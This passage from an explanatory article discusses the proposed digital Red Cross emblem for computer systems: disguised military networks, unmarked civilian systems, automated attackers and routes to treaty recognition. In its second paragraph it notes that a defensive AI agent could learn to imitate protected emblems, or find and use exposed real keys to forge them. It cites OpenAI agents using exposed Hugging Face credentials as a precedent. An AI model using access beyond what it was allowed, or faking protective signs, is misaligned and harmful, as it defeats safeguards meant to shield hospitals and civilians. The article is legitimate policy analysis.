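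A fake website with a red cross on it clearly uses the emblem, but lawyers disagree about whether web domains, network addresses and other technical data that merely suggest a Red Cross connection do too. Kwik and Wiese think a defensive agent may lawfully disguise a military network as an ordinary civilian one, because the law mainly bans pretending to be a civilian in order to kill, injure or capture. An attacker's AI may therefore come across military servers that lawfully look like an insurance company's, which makes it riskier to infer a system's status from its appearance.

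Kwik and Wiese suggest training defensive agents not to imitate certain names, signs and addresses, though they acknowledge that this is technically difficult to combine with trial-and-error learning. They also recommend ADEM because an agent is extremely unlikely to forge its certificates. This safeguard would work only if attackers check the signature, and an agent might still find and use a real key, as OpenAI's agents did with exposed Hugging Face credentials. Lawyers may also overlook the danger because a purely defensive program might not count as a weapon that needs legal review.

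### Systems without a mark

Most civilian systems could never carry the emblem, because organisations such as schools, banks, shops and power companies have no right to the red cross. In his Lieber Institute post, Liivoja stresses that even some medical facilities and many humanitarian organisations do not qualify. He sees a dilemma for the project's supporters, who may lose support now if they are open about these restrictions but could cause disappointment later if they are vague.

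The emblem also might not cover some of a hospital's most important systems. A hospital needs electricity and water, but the companies that supply them generally can't use the emblem. A commercial data centre can't mark a whole server as medical if the server also holds other customers' data. A mail server that a health ministry shares with a foreign ministry wouldn't qualify either, so an attacker who checked it for an emblem would not learn that the health ministry uses it.

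A hospital that chooses not to display the emblem keeps its full protection, but an attacker might wrongly conclude that anything unmarked is a lawful target. Rodenhäuser and colleagues warn that operators could become careless, looking only for the emblem instead of verifying that the target is military. Automation could make this mistake more common, because checking for a mark is much easier to program than establishing that an army uses an unmarked server.

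Governments could in theory mark military systems instead, so that attackers would leave everything else alone, but a public list of military computers would invite attacks on them. At the start of a war, states would also have to publish information they had kept secret until then.

Cultural sites, civil defence and installations such as dams and nuclear power stations already have physical signs and may later get digital ones. Most homes and businesses would still not be covered.

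A mark also restrains only attackers who look for it and choose to respect it. It would not have stopped WannaCry, which did not check whose computers it infected, from locking computers in British hospitals. Even an attacker willing to respect the emblem might be unable to check for it. The IETF's initial work covers only systems with internet domain names, which many machines lack. If checking an emblem also required an internet connection, a tool could not do it inside an isolated network, where software is most likely to have to decide without a human. Fainchtein and colleagues want the overall design to work without internet access but would let individual standards depend on it.

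### Routes into law

States have not yet given the digital emblem legal status. In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a resolution by consensus that encouraged the ICRC to keep working on the idea. Nearly 160 technology companies then promised to support it, but neither the resolution nor the companies' promise commits armies to look for the emblem.

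The simplest way to add a digital emblem to treaty law is to revise Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers signals such as the flashing blue light on medical aircraft. States last amended the annex in 1993, and the Protocol has a simplified procedure for amending it. They could also negotiate a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as they did in 2005 to create the red crystal. This would take longer, but states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, could join it. Warring parties could instead agree between themselves to recognise digital emblems, though they would have to negotiate and set up the system while fighting each other.

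Liivoja is cautiously hopeful because the change would be mostly technical and would not alter who is protected. Legal recognition would also settle part of the uncertainty about misuse. Once a treaty defines the digital emblem, the existing rules against abusing the red cross would apply to it fully. A state whose defensive agent displayed a false emblem could no longer argue that the mark had no legal meaning.
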